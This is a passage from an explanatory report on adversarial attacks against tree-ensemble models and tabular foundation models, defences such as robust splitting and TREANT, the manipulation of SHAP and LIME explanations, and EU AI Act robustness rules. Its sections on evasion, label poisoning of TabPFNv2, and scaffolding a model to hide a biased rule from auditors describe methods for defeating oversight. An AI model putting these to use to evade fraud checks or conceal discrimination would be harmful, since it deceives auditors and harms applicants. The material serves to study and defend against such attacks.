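An ordinary training algorithm puts each threshold where it best separates the training records, even when many of them lie close to it. A small change to those records can then send them down the wrong branch. Unlike Feedzai's retraining on altered payments, robust splitting also takes into account how close the records lie to a threshold when choosing it.

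### Scoring a split by its worst case

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with ten points that have two fields each. A split on the second field classifies eight of the ten points correctly, an accuracy of 0.8. But all ten lie so close to the threshold that an attacker can push any of them across it, and moving only the eight correct points reduces the accuracy to 0. A split on the first field keeps an accuracy of 0.7 whatever the attacker does. Robust training therefore selects the split on the first field, whereas ordinary training selects the one on the second.

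The method scales every field to a range of 0 to 1 and lets the attacker change each one by up to ε. Each node tests one field, so changes to the others don't affect which branch a record takes there. Only records whose value in the tested field is within ε of the threshold can switch branches. Chen and colleagues call these records the ambiguity set.

Training then becomes a max-min problem. For each possible feature and threshold, the algorithm looks for the arrangement of the ambiguity set that gives the split its lowest score. It then chooses the feature and threshold whose lowest score is highest.

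Finding the exact minimum takes too long. An ambiguity set of 20 records can be divided between the branches in 2^20 ways, about a million, and training would have to repeat the search for every threshold on every field at every node. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues therefore check only four cases: no record moves, all the ambiguous records go left, all of them go right, or each one switches to the opposite branch. They use the lowest of the four scores in place of the true minimum.

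A small invented example shows the effect. Ten payments reach the first node of a fraud detector, five honest and five fraudulent, and the model starts by giving each a fraud probability of one half. In this first round, and without XGBoost's penalties for complex trees, its score for a split simplifies to

½ × [(h_L − f_L)² / n_L + (h_R − f_R)² / n_R − (h − f)² / n],

where h, f and n are the numbers of honest payments, fraudulent payments and all payments on the left, on the right, or at the node as a whole. The last term is zero here because the node has as many frauds as honest payments.

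A threshold at €100 separates the two classes, with all the honest payments below it and all the frauds above. But the attacker can change an amount by €10, and three honest payments are between €90 and €100, while three frauds are between €100 and €110.

| Case | Left branch | Right branch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment moves | 5 honest | 5 frauds | 5.0 |
| All six go left | 5 honest, 3 frauds | 2 frauds | 1.25 |
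| All six go right | 2 honest | 3 honest, 5 frauds | 1.25 |
| All six switch | 2 honest, 3 frauds | 3 honest, 2 frauds | 0.2 |

The robust score of this split is 0.2. An alternative split, on the time since the last payment, might put four honest payments and one fraud on one side, and one honest payment and four frauds on the other. Its ordinary score is only 1.8, but if no payment is close enough to the threshold to cross it, the score stays the same in all four cases. Robust training would therefore choose the time, even though ordinary training would choose the amount.

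The four cases may not include the worst one. If all three ambiguous honest payments go right but only two of the three frauds go left, each branch has equal numbers of both classes and the score is zero. For single trees, Chen and colleagues use a slower approximation that searches for this kind of balance. Its running time grows with the square of the number of records at the node, so it would be impractical on a table like HIGGS, which has 10.5 million training records.

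The calculation also allows the attacker to alter honest payments, although honest customers would not change a payment to confuse the bank. A robust split may therefore lose accuracy by guarding against changes that never happen.

### What robust splitting gained and cost

Chen and colleagues built the four-case method into XGBoost and compared the resulting models with ordinary ones. The distances below are average minimal L∞ distances, which they computed with the exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues.

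| Data set | Test records | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Distance, ordinary | Distance, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 137 | 0.964 | 0.978 | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 154 | 0.773 | 0.786 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| cod-rna (RNA sequences) | 271,617 | 0.965 | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| ijcnn1 | 91,701 | 0.980 | 0.959 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 1,990 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.064 | 0.315 |

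On the two medical datasets, the smallest change that flips a decision more than doubled, and the models lost no accuracy. For a field that ranges from 0 to 200, the diabetes result would mean that this smallest change averages about 23 instead of 9, if the other fields can also change by the same fraction of their ranges.

The accuracy figures for these two datasets are weak evidence because the test sets are so small that a real loss of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The robust model classified two more records correctly than the ordinary one on each dataset (134 against 132 on breast cancer, and 121 against 119 on diabetes). When the researchers trained a single robust tree on the same diabetes data, its accuracy was 0.688, against 0.747 for an ordinary tree, a difference of about nine errors.

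On cod-rna, the error rate rose from 3.5% to 12%, or about 23,000 more mistakes on the test set, which is too large an increase to be explained by chance. The average distance increased only from 0.034 to 0.054. A bank would be unlikely to accept that trade-off in a fraud model. The robust HIGGS model also lost about five percentage points of accuracy, from 0.760 to 0.709.

The ε used in training may be part of the reason. The researchers set it to 0.2 on cod-rna, so training treated any record within a fifth of a field's range on either side of a threshold as one that could be moved across it. If the values cluster together, that could be most of the records. Increasing the number of trees from 80 to 200 raised accuracy to 0.925, still below the ordinary model's, but slightly reduced the average distance to the adversarial examples an attack found, from 0.062 to 0.058.

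Training against changes of up to ε also does not guarantee that a model will withstand them. The diabetes model trained with ε at 0.2 has an average minimal distance of 0.114, so attackers can flip many of its decisions with changes smaller than 0.2. Each split resists changes to one field at one node, but an attacker can cross several thresholds in different trees at once.

The result on handwritten digits is the most impressive in the table, with a fivefold increase in distance and about two extra errors. The L1 and L2 distances also rose, from 0.721 to 1.843 and from 0.182 to 0.781, whereas adversarial boosting had reduced both. Chen and colleagues suggest that adversarial boosting failed because each training attack targets only the model built so far. Later trees learn from the newer attacks, but the fragile early trees remain in the ensemble. Robust splitting avoids this because it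 applies from the first tree.

On the full set of ten digits, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary models were far less robust than robustly trained ones at every tree depth. Training shallower trees, a simpler remedy that leaves fewer thresholds for a record to cross, therefore did not close the gap.

### Training against a provable limit

An average distance can rise because already safe decisions become safer. The robust test error (100% minus the robust accuracy over all test records) is a more direct measure. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, train boosted trees to reduce an upper bound on this error.

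The simplest case is an ensemble of stumps, which are trees with a single test. Since each stump depends on one field, an analyst can find the attacker's best value for each field separately and add up the results. This gives the exact worst case in time proportional to T log T for T stumps. This method does not work for deeper trees, where one path can test several fields.

For those, Andriushchenko and Hein use the simplest estimate from the junction example in the previous section, which adds up the values of each tree's worst reachable leaf. This total is always at least as bad as the ensemble's true worst case, and can be worse.

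At each step, the training algorithm chooses the split and leaf values that most reduce the loss calculated from the same total. It then prunes the finished tree, which ensures that every new tree lowers the limit on the training loss. The four-case approximation does not guarantee this, because it may never check the worst arrangement.

The table compares three kinds of boosted trees. In each cell, the first figure is the error without an attack and the second is the robust test error.

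| Data set and budget | Ordinary training | Robust splitting (four cases) | Training on the provable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 0.7% / 81.0% | 0.7% / 13.1% | 0.7% / 6.6% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 22.7% / 55.2% | 22.1% / 40.3% | 27.3% / 35.7% |
| cod-rna, 0.025 | 3.4% / 37.6% | 10.2% / 24.2% | 6.9% / 21.3% |

Training on the provable limit gave the lowest robust error on all eight data sets compared, most of which were image data sets. It also lost less ordinary accuracy than robust splitting did on cod-rna.

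The diabetes results are less clear. Compared with robust splitting, the provable method lowers the robust error by 4.6 percentage points but raises the ordinary error by 5.2. If some records arrive unaltered and the rest have the most harmful change allowed, the provable method makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 53% of records are altered, which few clinics or banks would expect. If the test set again had 154 records, each difference is only seven or eight people, so neither is a firm finding.

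Training on the limit also makes models easier to check. For the diabetes model trained this way, the quick pessimistic sum gives a robust error of 35.7%, the same as the exact solver. For the ordinary model, the sum gives 61.7%, while the true figure is 55.2%. An analyst who trains on the limit can therefore often skip the solver. Large-spread forests are also easier to verify, because they keep the thresholds of different trees apart.

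Robust training is slower than standard training. Its time grows with the square of the number of records, so ten times as many records take about a hundred times as long, whereas XGBoost's training time grows only slightly faster than the number of records. *Learning Robust XGBoost Ensembles for Regression Tasks* (Sharma, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) reduces the computation for each split with a formula that gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss in constant time.

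Their method works with any differentiable loss function, and they apply it to regression, where a model predicts a number such as the size of a financial loss. Robustness here means how little the predictions worsen under attack, since a regression model has no decision to flip. Sharma and colleagues tested the method on 19 data sets with input changes of up to 0.05. The largest gains in robustness they report are 44% over the previous best method and 113% over ordinary XGBoost.

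### Attackers with rules and costs

All of these methods let the attacker move every field by the same amount in either direction. A borrower might overstate an income but would not understate it, and some changes are harder to make than others. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) instead describes the attacker by a list of rules and a budget. Each rule specifies a field, the values for which it applies, the change it permits and how much of the budget it uses. The attacker may apply the rules in any order, as often as the budget allows.

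For a table of 30,000 credit-card clients, the rules are:

- Reduce the recorded repayment delay for August or September by one month, if the delay is no more than five months.
- Lower September's bill by 4,000 New Taiwan dollars, if it is between 20,000 and 500,000.
- Raise the credit limit by 20,000 dollars, if it is below 200,000.

Each change costs 10, so a budget of 60 pays for six of them.

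TREANT divides the records at each possible split into those that always go left, those that always go right and those the attacker can send either way, much as robust splitting does. It then chooses the two leaf values together, counting each movable record at whichever leaf gives the larger error. For the usual measures of error, this problem is convex, so it has no false minima and a standard solver can handle it without listing every way the attacker could arrange the movable records.

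A second difficulty arises as the tree grows. In an example from Calzavara and colleagues, a tree has to predict the values of seven records: −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. An ordinary tree with one split sends the first three left, where it predicts −1, and the others right, where it predicts 2, for a total squared error of 2. The attacker can push the third record, whose true value is 0, to the right, which raises the error to 5. TREANT accounts for this attack by choosing leaf values of −1.5 and 1.6, which reduces the worst-case error to 3.7.

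Suppose the algorithm now splits the right-hand leaf again, on a field the attacker cannot change, and gives the new leaves the values 1 and 2. The attacker gains more by leaving the third record on the left, because −1.5 is further from 0 than 1. The worst-case error rises to 3.75, making the larger tree worse than the smaller one. TREANT prevents this by restricting the new leaf values so that the attacker's earlier move remains at least as damaging as any alternative. With 1.5 and 2 as the new values, the worst-case error falls to 3. Calzavara and colleagues call this property attack invariance and criticise robust splitting for lacking it.

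A forest of TREANT trees was tested by listing every attack that could change a record's path through the trees. On the credit table, with a budget of 60 in both training and testing, the forest had an AUC of 0.744 under attack, compared with 0.622 for adversarial boosting and 0.613 for robust splitting. With a budget of 10, its advantage was much smaller, with an AUC of 0.765 compared with 0.749 for adversarial boosting and 0.748 for robust splitting.

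These rules are closer to how people behave than an L∞ budget is, but they don't describe a feasible attack, because a client cannot edit the repayment history or credit limit in a bank's records. The researchers chose the fields after examining which ones mattered to the prediction and how their values were distributed. The result shows that training can use one-sided changes and costs, but a lender would still have to write rules for the fields its applicants control.

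The comparison with adversarial boosting may also overstate TREANT's advantage. It compares a forest with a boosted model, and ordinary forests were more robust than ordinary boosted trees in the same experiments, so some of the gap between 0.744 and 0.622 could come from the kind of ensemble.

The studies disagree about which of the older defences is better. In the tests by Calzavara and colleagues, robust splitting usually did worse than adversarial boosting. Andriushchenko and Hein found that robust splitting had lower robust error than their own version of adversarial training on six of eight data sets. Calzavara and colleagues defined the attacker by rules, while Andriushchenko and Hein used the L∞ changes for which robust splitting was designed. The studies also used different attacks for adversarial training. Calzavara and colleagues used the strongest they could list, while Andriushchenko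 and Hein used ten steps of a random search.

### Forests against boosted trees

Calzavara and colleagues found that ordinary forests generally lost less performance under attack than ordinary boosted trees. On a wine-quality dataset, an attacker with half the maximum budget reduced the AUC of the boosted trees by between 25.8% and 40.6%, and the forest's by between 15.5% and 28.4%. The researchers suggest that boosting is more likely to overfit, which makes its predictions depend on small details of the training data. They consider neither model reliable without a defence, because even the forest's losses were large.

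Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern, also in 2019. Their ordinary forests had larger minimal distances than their ordinary boosted trees on all three data sets used for both. On breast cancer and diabetes, however, the forests had 60 trees and the boosted models only 4 and 20 respectively, so ensemble size could explain the difference.

The digit models are a fairer comparison because each has 1,000 trees of depth four. The average minimal distance was 0.121 for the forest and 0.064 for the boosted trees, but the forest made about 34 errors on 1,990 images, while the boosted trees made about four. After robust splitting, the distances were nearly equal, at 0.341 and 0.315, so a firm that trains for robustness has less reason to give up boosting.

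Later evidence only partly supports the advantage of forests. In 2026 experiments by Rajhans and Khawarey, the forests, which also had deeper trees, withstood Square Attack better than XGBoost on three of four data sets, though only narrowly on two of them, and did worse on the fourth. A firm can reasonably expect an undefended forest to be more robust, but the advantage is too inconsistent to replace testing on its own data.

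### Replacing the trees with a foundation model

Tabular foundation models now compete with trees on accuracy, so a firm might consider switching to one instead of hardening its trees. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested whether two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, resist evasion attacks on data about phishing websites, loans and the survival of intensive-care patients. Their strongest attack follows the model's gradient, then, where that fails, uses a slower evolutionary search. Both stages enforce the rules that make a record valid.

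These are evasion attacks, so the attacker does not alter the labelled rows that the model consults. The attacker knows those rows and the model's weights, and has a budget of 0.5.

On the loan data, TabPFNv2 classified 8.5% of the positive cases correctly under attack, and TabICL 10.2%. The most robust specialised model, a neural network called STG, classified 52.6% correctly. The errors include cases that a model misclassifies even without an attack. Djilani and colleagues conclude that the foundation models are as vulnerable as trees and specialised neural networks, and sometimes more so.

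Attackers can use a foundation model as a substitute for the target, so these models pose a threat even to systems that keep using tree ensembles. Djilani and colleagues found that adversarial inputs computed on a foundation model also caused errors in random forests and XGBoost. This kind of transfer attack is easier to prepare because the substitute needs some labelled rows but no training.

Another defence for the foundation models gradually replaces some of the labelled rows with attacked versions that keep their correct labels, leaving the model's weights unchanged. On the loan data, this raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2% and worked better than retraining the weights. An adversarially trained STG network reached 81.5%, so the defence helps but does not make the foundation models the safer choice.

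Attackers can also target the labelled rows. Biloš and colleagues designed attacks around how each model makes its predictions. One of them, hub poisoning, flips the labels of the rows to which TabPFNv2 gives the most weight. This is poisoning rather than evasion because it alters training data, and an attacker needs a way to change the stored labels.

TabPFNv2 is vulnerable to false labels because its weighted vote can depend on very few rows. In the layer that best predicts the vote, the largest attention weight averaged 0.925 across the data sets. If a single row labelled "honest" holds more than half of the weight for a payment, changing that label to "fraud" reverses the vote. The effect is immediate because the model processes the rows again for each prediction. A tree ensemble would have to be retrained before a false label could affect it, and its leaves usually combine many records.

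Another attack, rank warp, distorts the distances TabICLv2 uses to compare a record with the average row of each class. This is evasion if the attacker changes only the new record, but if the labelled rows change too, the attacker has also altered the training data. A tree ensemble retrained on values that were stretched but not reordered would split the records exactly as before. It could still fail if the attacker stretched only the new records, because their values might cross its existing thresholds.

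Switching to neural networks would also make robustness harder to prove. Andriushchenko and Hein point out that exact solvers do not scale to large neural networks. For boosted trees trained on a provable limit, adding up one leaf value per tree is often enough to prove robustness.

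## Explanations of tree ensembles under attack

Robust training leaves some decisions that an attacker can still flip, so firms also rely on explanations. They expect staff who can see which fields produced a score to notice when something is wrong with it. For a large ensemble, a separate method computes the explanation, often as Shapley values. Whether the explanation protects anyone depends on what the method computes, who the attacker is and whom they are trying to deceive.

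### Dividing a score among its fields

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who produced it together. In a model, the players are the fields of a record, and the payoff is the difference between the output for that record and the average output. Each field's share, or attribution, is the average change in the output when that field becomes known, taken over every order in which the fields could become known. For M fields, the attribution of field i is

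φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where S runs over all sets of the other fields, |S| is the number of fields in S, and f(S) is the expected output when only those fields are known.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate feature attribution with a small tree for disease risk. The tree gives a risk of 80 to a patient with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is 20. Knowing that the patient has one of the symptoms raises the expected risk to 40, and knowing both raises it to 80. Whichever symptom becomes known first therefore adds 20, and the other adds 40. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom 30, and together they account for the rise from 20 to 80.

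With 100 fields, there are 2^100 possible sets of fields, far too many to check. Lundberg and colleagues introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm that passes down each tree once and tracks the proportion of all sets that would reach each leaf. It took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 fields.

The two versions of TreeSHAP treat unknown fields differently. The path-dependent version follows both branches and weights each by the number of training records that took it. The interventional version fills in the unknown field with values from a set of comparison records, called background data.

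*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that the path-dependent version can rank the fields differently for two trees that compute the same function. This happens with the disease tree if the symptoms usually occur together. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have both symptoms, 40 have neither, 10 have only a fever and 10 have only a cough. For a patient with both, the path-dependent version gives the fever 36 and the cough 12 if the tree tests for fever first. A tree that tests for a cough first makes the same predictions, but the two numbers are swapped. The interventional version gives each symptom 24 in both trees.

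### An exact explanation of an altered payment

The toy fraud detector shows what an explanation looks like after an attack. The background is a single ordinary payment of €50, made an hour after the previous purchase, with a score of −2.7. Each payment in the table was made four minutes after the previous purchase.

| Amount | Score | Decision | Attribution to amount | Attribution to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
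| €260 | 2.1 | Blocked | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| €120 | 0.9 | Blocked | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| €100 | −1.1 | Approved | 0.3 | 1.3 |

For the €120 payment, changing the amount before the time raises the score by 2.0, from −2.7 to −0.7, and changing it after the time raises the score by 2.6, from −1.7 to 0.9. The average increase is 2.3.

When the thief cuts the payment to €100, the attribution to the amount drops to 0.3. This explains the new score accurately, because the amount now does little to raise it. But an honest customer who spent €100 after four minutes would get the same two attributions, so an analyst can't tell from them that the thief chose the amount to get past the detector.

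An explanation can also change while the decision stays the same. Reducing a payment from €260 to €250 lowers the attribution to the amount from 3.5 to 2.3, but the bank blocks the payment in both cases.

### How far attributions drift

Rajhans and Khawarey measured this kind of change on the random forests and XGBoost models that they attacked with ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump. They used interventional TreeSHAP to explain each record before and after an attack. The average absolute change in a field's attribution is the drift, D(ε), at a budget of ε standard deviations. Their Explainability Stability Index (ESI) is

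ESI = 1 − the average of D(ε) / D(0.3), for ε from 0 to 0.3.

If drift grows in proportion to the budget, the ESI is 0.5. If nearly all of it appears at the smallest budget, the ESI is close to 0.

| Data set | Forest, ZOO | XGBoost, ZOO | Forest, Square Attack | XGBoost, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.287 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.155 |
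| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214 | 0.159 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.176 |

Every value is well below 0.5, so most of the drift came from very small changes to the input. On HIKARI-2021, Square Attack changes of 0.033 standard deviations produced 86% of the forest's maximum drift and 63% of XGBoost's.

Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that explanations of XGBoost are generally more fragile than those of forests. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the ZOO columns. When they repeated the ZOO comparison with five random seeds, the forest had the higher ESI in all five runs on UNSW-NB15 but in only three on NF-ToN-IoT. Under Square Attack, XGBoost had the higher ESI on HIKARI-2021.

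The researchers blame the reversal on the index, which compares each model only with its own maximum. They point out that XGBoost's absolute drift on HIKARI-2021 was about ten times the forest's. But they acknowledge elsewhere that TreeSHAP gives XGBoost's attributions in log-odds and the forest's in probabilities. A change of 0.1 in log-odds moves a probability by at most 0.025, so much of the tenfold gap could come from the difference in units.

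There is firmer evidence that attributions can change when predictions hardly do. ZOO barely reduced XGBoost's accuracy on the phishing data, yet the attributions still drifted. Rajhans and Khawarey warn that a security analyst could then investigate the wrong fields even though the label was right. That could happen, but the paper doesn't report how often the top-ranked field changed. Some drift is also desirable, because if an attack changes a model's score, an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong.

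The researchers also tried to harden the models by adding copies of training records altered by Square Attack, equal to 25% of the original training set, and retraining. This is closer to Feedzai's method than to robust splitting. On the phishing data, XGBoost's robustness index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, and its accuracy on unaltered records fell by only 0.001. The phishing forest's index fell slightly, from 0.769 to 0.720. On UNSW-NB15, the forest's index rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but its accuracy at the largest budget was still only 0.07.

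The robustness index measures accuracy under attack, not the stability of explanations, and Rajhans and Khawarey report no ESI for the retrained models. All the data come from security, so the results are a poor guide to lending or medicine.

### Hiding a biased rule

In the attacks described so far, an outsider alters a record and the firm explains its model honestly. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) instead considers a model owner who wants to use a discriminatory rule and hide it from customers and regulators.

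Their attack targets two methods that explain a model by querying it with artificial records. LIME adds random noise to every field of a record, collects the model's predictions and fits a linear model to them. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by replacing some fields with background values. Both tend to produce unusual combinations of values. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives the example of a large house with the price of a small one.

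The owner trains a second model to tell artificial records from real ones. The system applies the biased rule to records that look real and a harmless rule to those that look artificial, so the explanation describes the harmless rule. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compare this to the diesel cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

Slack and colleagues used a random forest of 100 trees as the detector. Their biased rules depended on one sensitive field, and the harmless rule depended on one unrelated field. The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive field from first place in the explanation. The last column shows how often the system built to deceive Kernel SHAP still made the same decision as the biased rule on real test records.

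| Data set | Sensitive field | LIME deceived | Kernel SHAP deceived | Same decision as biased rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The systems built to deceive LIME matched the biased rule on every test record, so hiding the rule did not reduce the discrimination. Deceiving Kernel SHAP meant discriminating less than the owner intended, though still a great deal. On German Credit, the system departed from the biased rule for a fifth of the real applicants. If the biased rule and the harmless rule used for artificial records agree half the time, the detector must have mistaken about 40% of real applicants for artificial ones.

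The attack also worked less often on Kernel SHAP when the harmless rule used two fields. The sensitive field then dropped from first place in the importance ranking for only 67% of COMPAS records and 71% of Communities and Crime records.

### Whether the trick works on TreeSHAP

Slack and colleagues did not test TreeSHAP. The path-dependent version computes its values from the trees and the number of training records that reached each node, so it sends the model no artificial records that a detector could recognise. If an auditor receives the trees that contain the biased rule, TreeSHAP should show the sensitive field's effect. The owner could supply a different set of trees, but the auditor could check whether they reproduce the decisions on real applicants.

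Interventional TreeSHAP is less clearly safe. An owner could write the whole system, including the detector, as one large tree ensemble. Interventional TreeSHAP would then calculate the ensemble's output for inputs that mix an applicant's values with background values, the artificial combinations that trigger the harmless rule. An auditor who can only query the model can't use TreeSHAP.

An attacker can also manipulate interventional TreeSHAP attributions by changing the background data, without changing the model or the input being explained. In the toy detector, the time of the €120 payment has an attribution of 1.3 when the background payment comes an hour after the previous one. If the background payment comes after five minutes instead, the attribution to time falls to zero and the attribution to the amount is 2.6.

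*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) turns this into an attack on an audit. The auditor wants to know how much of the difference in scores between two groups comes from a sensitive field. The company supplies the background records, choosing ones that make the field look unimportant while keeping the distribution of the model's outputs close to that of the full data.

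The experiments covered neural networks, random forests and XGBoost. On a Portuguese bank's customer records, where the experiments used only tree ensembles and TreeSHAP, the attack reduced the attribution to age by a median of about 90%. On the Communities and Crime dataset, the median reduction was about 50%. The auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation. The attack doesn't apply to TreeSHAP without background data, and it would fail if the auditor could draw the sample independently.

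Other researchers have tried to repair the explanation methods that query models. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja generated more realistic artificial records, which made LIME and Kernel SHAP harder to manipulate even when the owner's detector had access to the same generators. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) compares the model's prediction for each record with the labels of similar real records. If the predictions for artificial records look much less normal than those for real ones, the auditor has reason to suspect that the model secretly switches its behavior on artificial records. The method also recovered the concealed fields, and it requires only query access to the model and a collection of real records.

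These defences target one kind of deception. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that rearrange a model's outputs and require no data to prepare. Exact Shapley values can't detect them because the averages behind the values stay the same. The estimates in common software do detect some. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that an owner can pass off an unfair model as fair, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations and doesn't inspect the model.

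### What an applicant or a doctor can check

Filom and colleagues note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell refused applicants the main factors behind the decision. This can't expose a borrower who exaggerates their income and gets the loan, because there is no refusal to explain. If a dishonest applicant is refused, the reasons may even help them by indicating which fields to change on the next application.

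Explanations are more useful when someone else's error or tampering has damaged the file. An applicant refused because of missed payments knows whether they missed any and can dispute the record, but cannot check whether the lender gave the real reason. In the German Credit experiment, the harmless rule used the loan rate as a percentage of income. A lender could give that as the reason for a refusal based on gender, and the applicant would find the stated percentage correct.

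Dishonest model owners don't usually target doctors who read risk scores, and a doctor may be able to examine the patient. The danger is a wrong input that the explanation method assumes is correct. In the invented sepsis tree from the section on clinical scores, the patient had a blood pressure of 94 and a lactate of 3.1. The background in this calculation is a healthy patient with a blood pressure of 120 and a lactate of 1.2.

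| Recorded lactate | Probability of sepsis | Attribution to lactate | Attribution to blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (true value) | 0.71 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 1.9 (altered value) | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows are exact. After the alteration, the low blood pressure also drops out of the explanation, because the tree tests it only when lactate is high. A doctor who checked only the fields with large attributions would find nothing to investigate, but one who noticed that a pressure of 94 didn't fit such a low risk could order the lactate test again.

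## What laws and supervisors require, and what organisations test

Before putting a model into use, a lender or device maker can search for inputs that an attacker could use to flip its decisions, known as evasion attacks. Whether it must do so depends on where it operates and what the model is for. The EU's AI Act will oblige providers of credit scores and many clinical scores to deal with evasion attacks where appropriate, but it exempts fraud detectors. American bank supervisors have issued only guidance, which does not mention such attacks. The FDA recommends that makers of AI-enabled devices consider them.

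### What the AI Act asks for

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which often concerns shifts in the data. Article 15 of the Act covers both. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, such as a creatinine level in the wrong unit. Paragraph 5 covers attacks and requires the provider's technical solutions to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to inputs designed to cause model errors.

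Measures against evasion attacks are therefore compulsory where appropriate, but the article prescribes no test, perturbation budget, minimum robust accuracy or type of attack. The Act is more explicit about the most powerful general-purpose models, whose providers must conduct and document adversarial testing under Article 55. The duty to test a credit model is only inferred, because a lender can hardly show that its measures work without trying an attack. The lender chooses the attack and could pick one that is as weak against boosted trees as ZOO.

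Paragraph 5 also refers to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. An intruder who edits loan files clearly fits that description. A borrower who inflates the income on their own application is a harder case. The lender invited them to apply and might call this ordinary dishonesty, but an income chosen to get past the model is an input designed to make it err. The paragraph does not cover a lender that hides a biased rule from its auditors, because the lender is not a third party.

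### Which models it covers, and from when

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed them, partly because of delays in preparing technical standards. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are products, or parts of products, covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

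| Model | Route into the Act | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score for consumer loans or mortgages | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Card-fraud detector | Exempt | Never |
| Emergency-department triage without clinical assessment | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Clinical score that is a medical device needing outside assessment | Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Collision warning in a road vehicle | Annex I, Section B | Not directly |

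Article 15 does not apply directly to products in Section B, which include road vehicles and aircraft. Its requirements can bind the manufacturers of these products only through the laws of their own sector.

Whether a credit model counts as high-risk depends more on its purpose than on its design. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classifies a score based on payment behaviour and income as high-risk if it supports decisions on consumer credit or mortgages. This applies even when a credit agency calculates the score and someone else makes the decision. A model that a bank uses solely to monitor existing loans for early signs of default is not in this category, even if it contains the same trees.

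The fraud exemption also has limits. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, published on Mondaq by the law firm William Fry, explains that under the draft a system is not high-risk if its main intended use is fraud detection. Anti-money-laundering systems are normally excluded too, unless they also assess creditworthiness. The article adds that the draft has no such exclusion for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

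The exemption means that Article 15 does not cover the models whose attackers have the clearest motive. There is a reasonable case for it, because Annex III protects people's access to essential services, and a bank that loses money to fraud already has a reason to test its detector. This argument is weaker for insurance claims, where Finlayson and colleagues saw a strong financial motive for attacks. The European Commission does not classify claims management in private health insurance as high-risk. The high-risk category does include a public authority's system that flags sickness-benefit applications for suspected fraud.

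For medical devices, the current date is August 2028, but this may change. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes the revision of Europe's device laws as the main forum for settling how they fit with the AI Act. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, which would exempt them from the Act's high-risk requirements, as the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard explains. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the governments' preference for parallel requirements prevailed in the Omnibus negotiations, and the EU moved only machinery to Section B. The EU also gave the Commission until August 2027 to specify where device law already offers equivalent protection. The Commission may limit Article 15 in those areas.

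The high-risk rules also exempt some older systems. If a bank puts a credit model into service before 2 December 2027, the rules apply only once the bank significantly changes the model's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Union explains the exemption by saying that the design has not changed, but it is unclear whether monthly retraining on fresh data counts as a change. Robust training might well count, since it alters how the trees choose their thresholds, and this could give a lender a legal reason not to make a fragile model more robust.

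### American guidance

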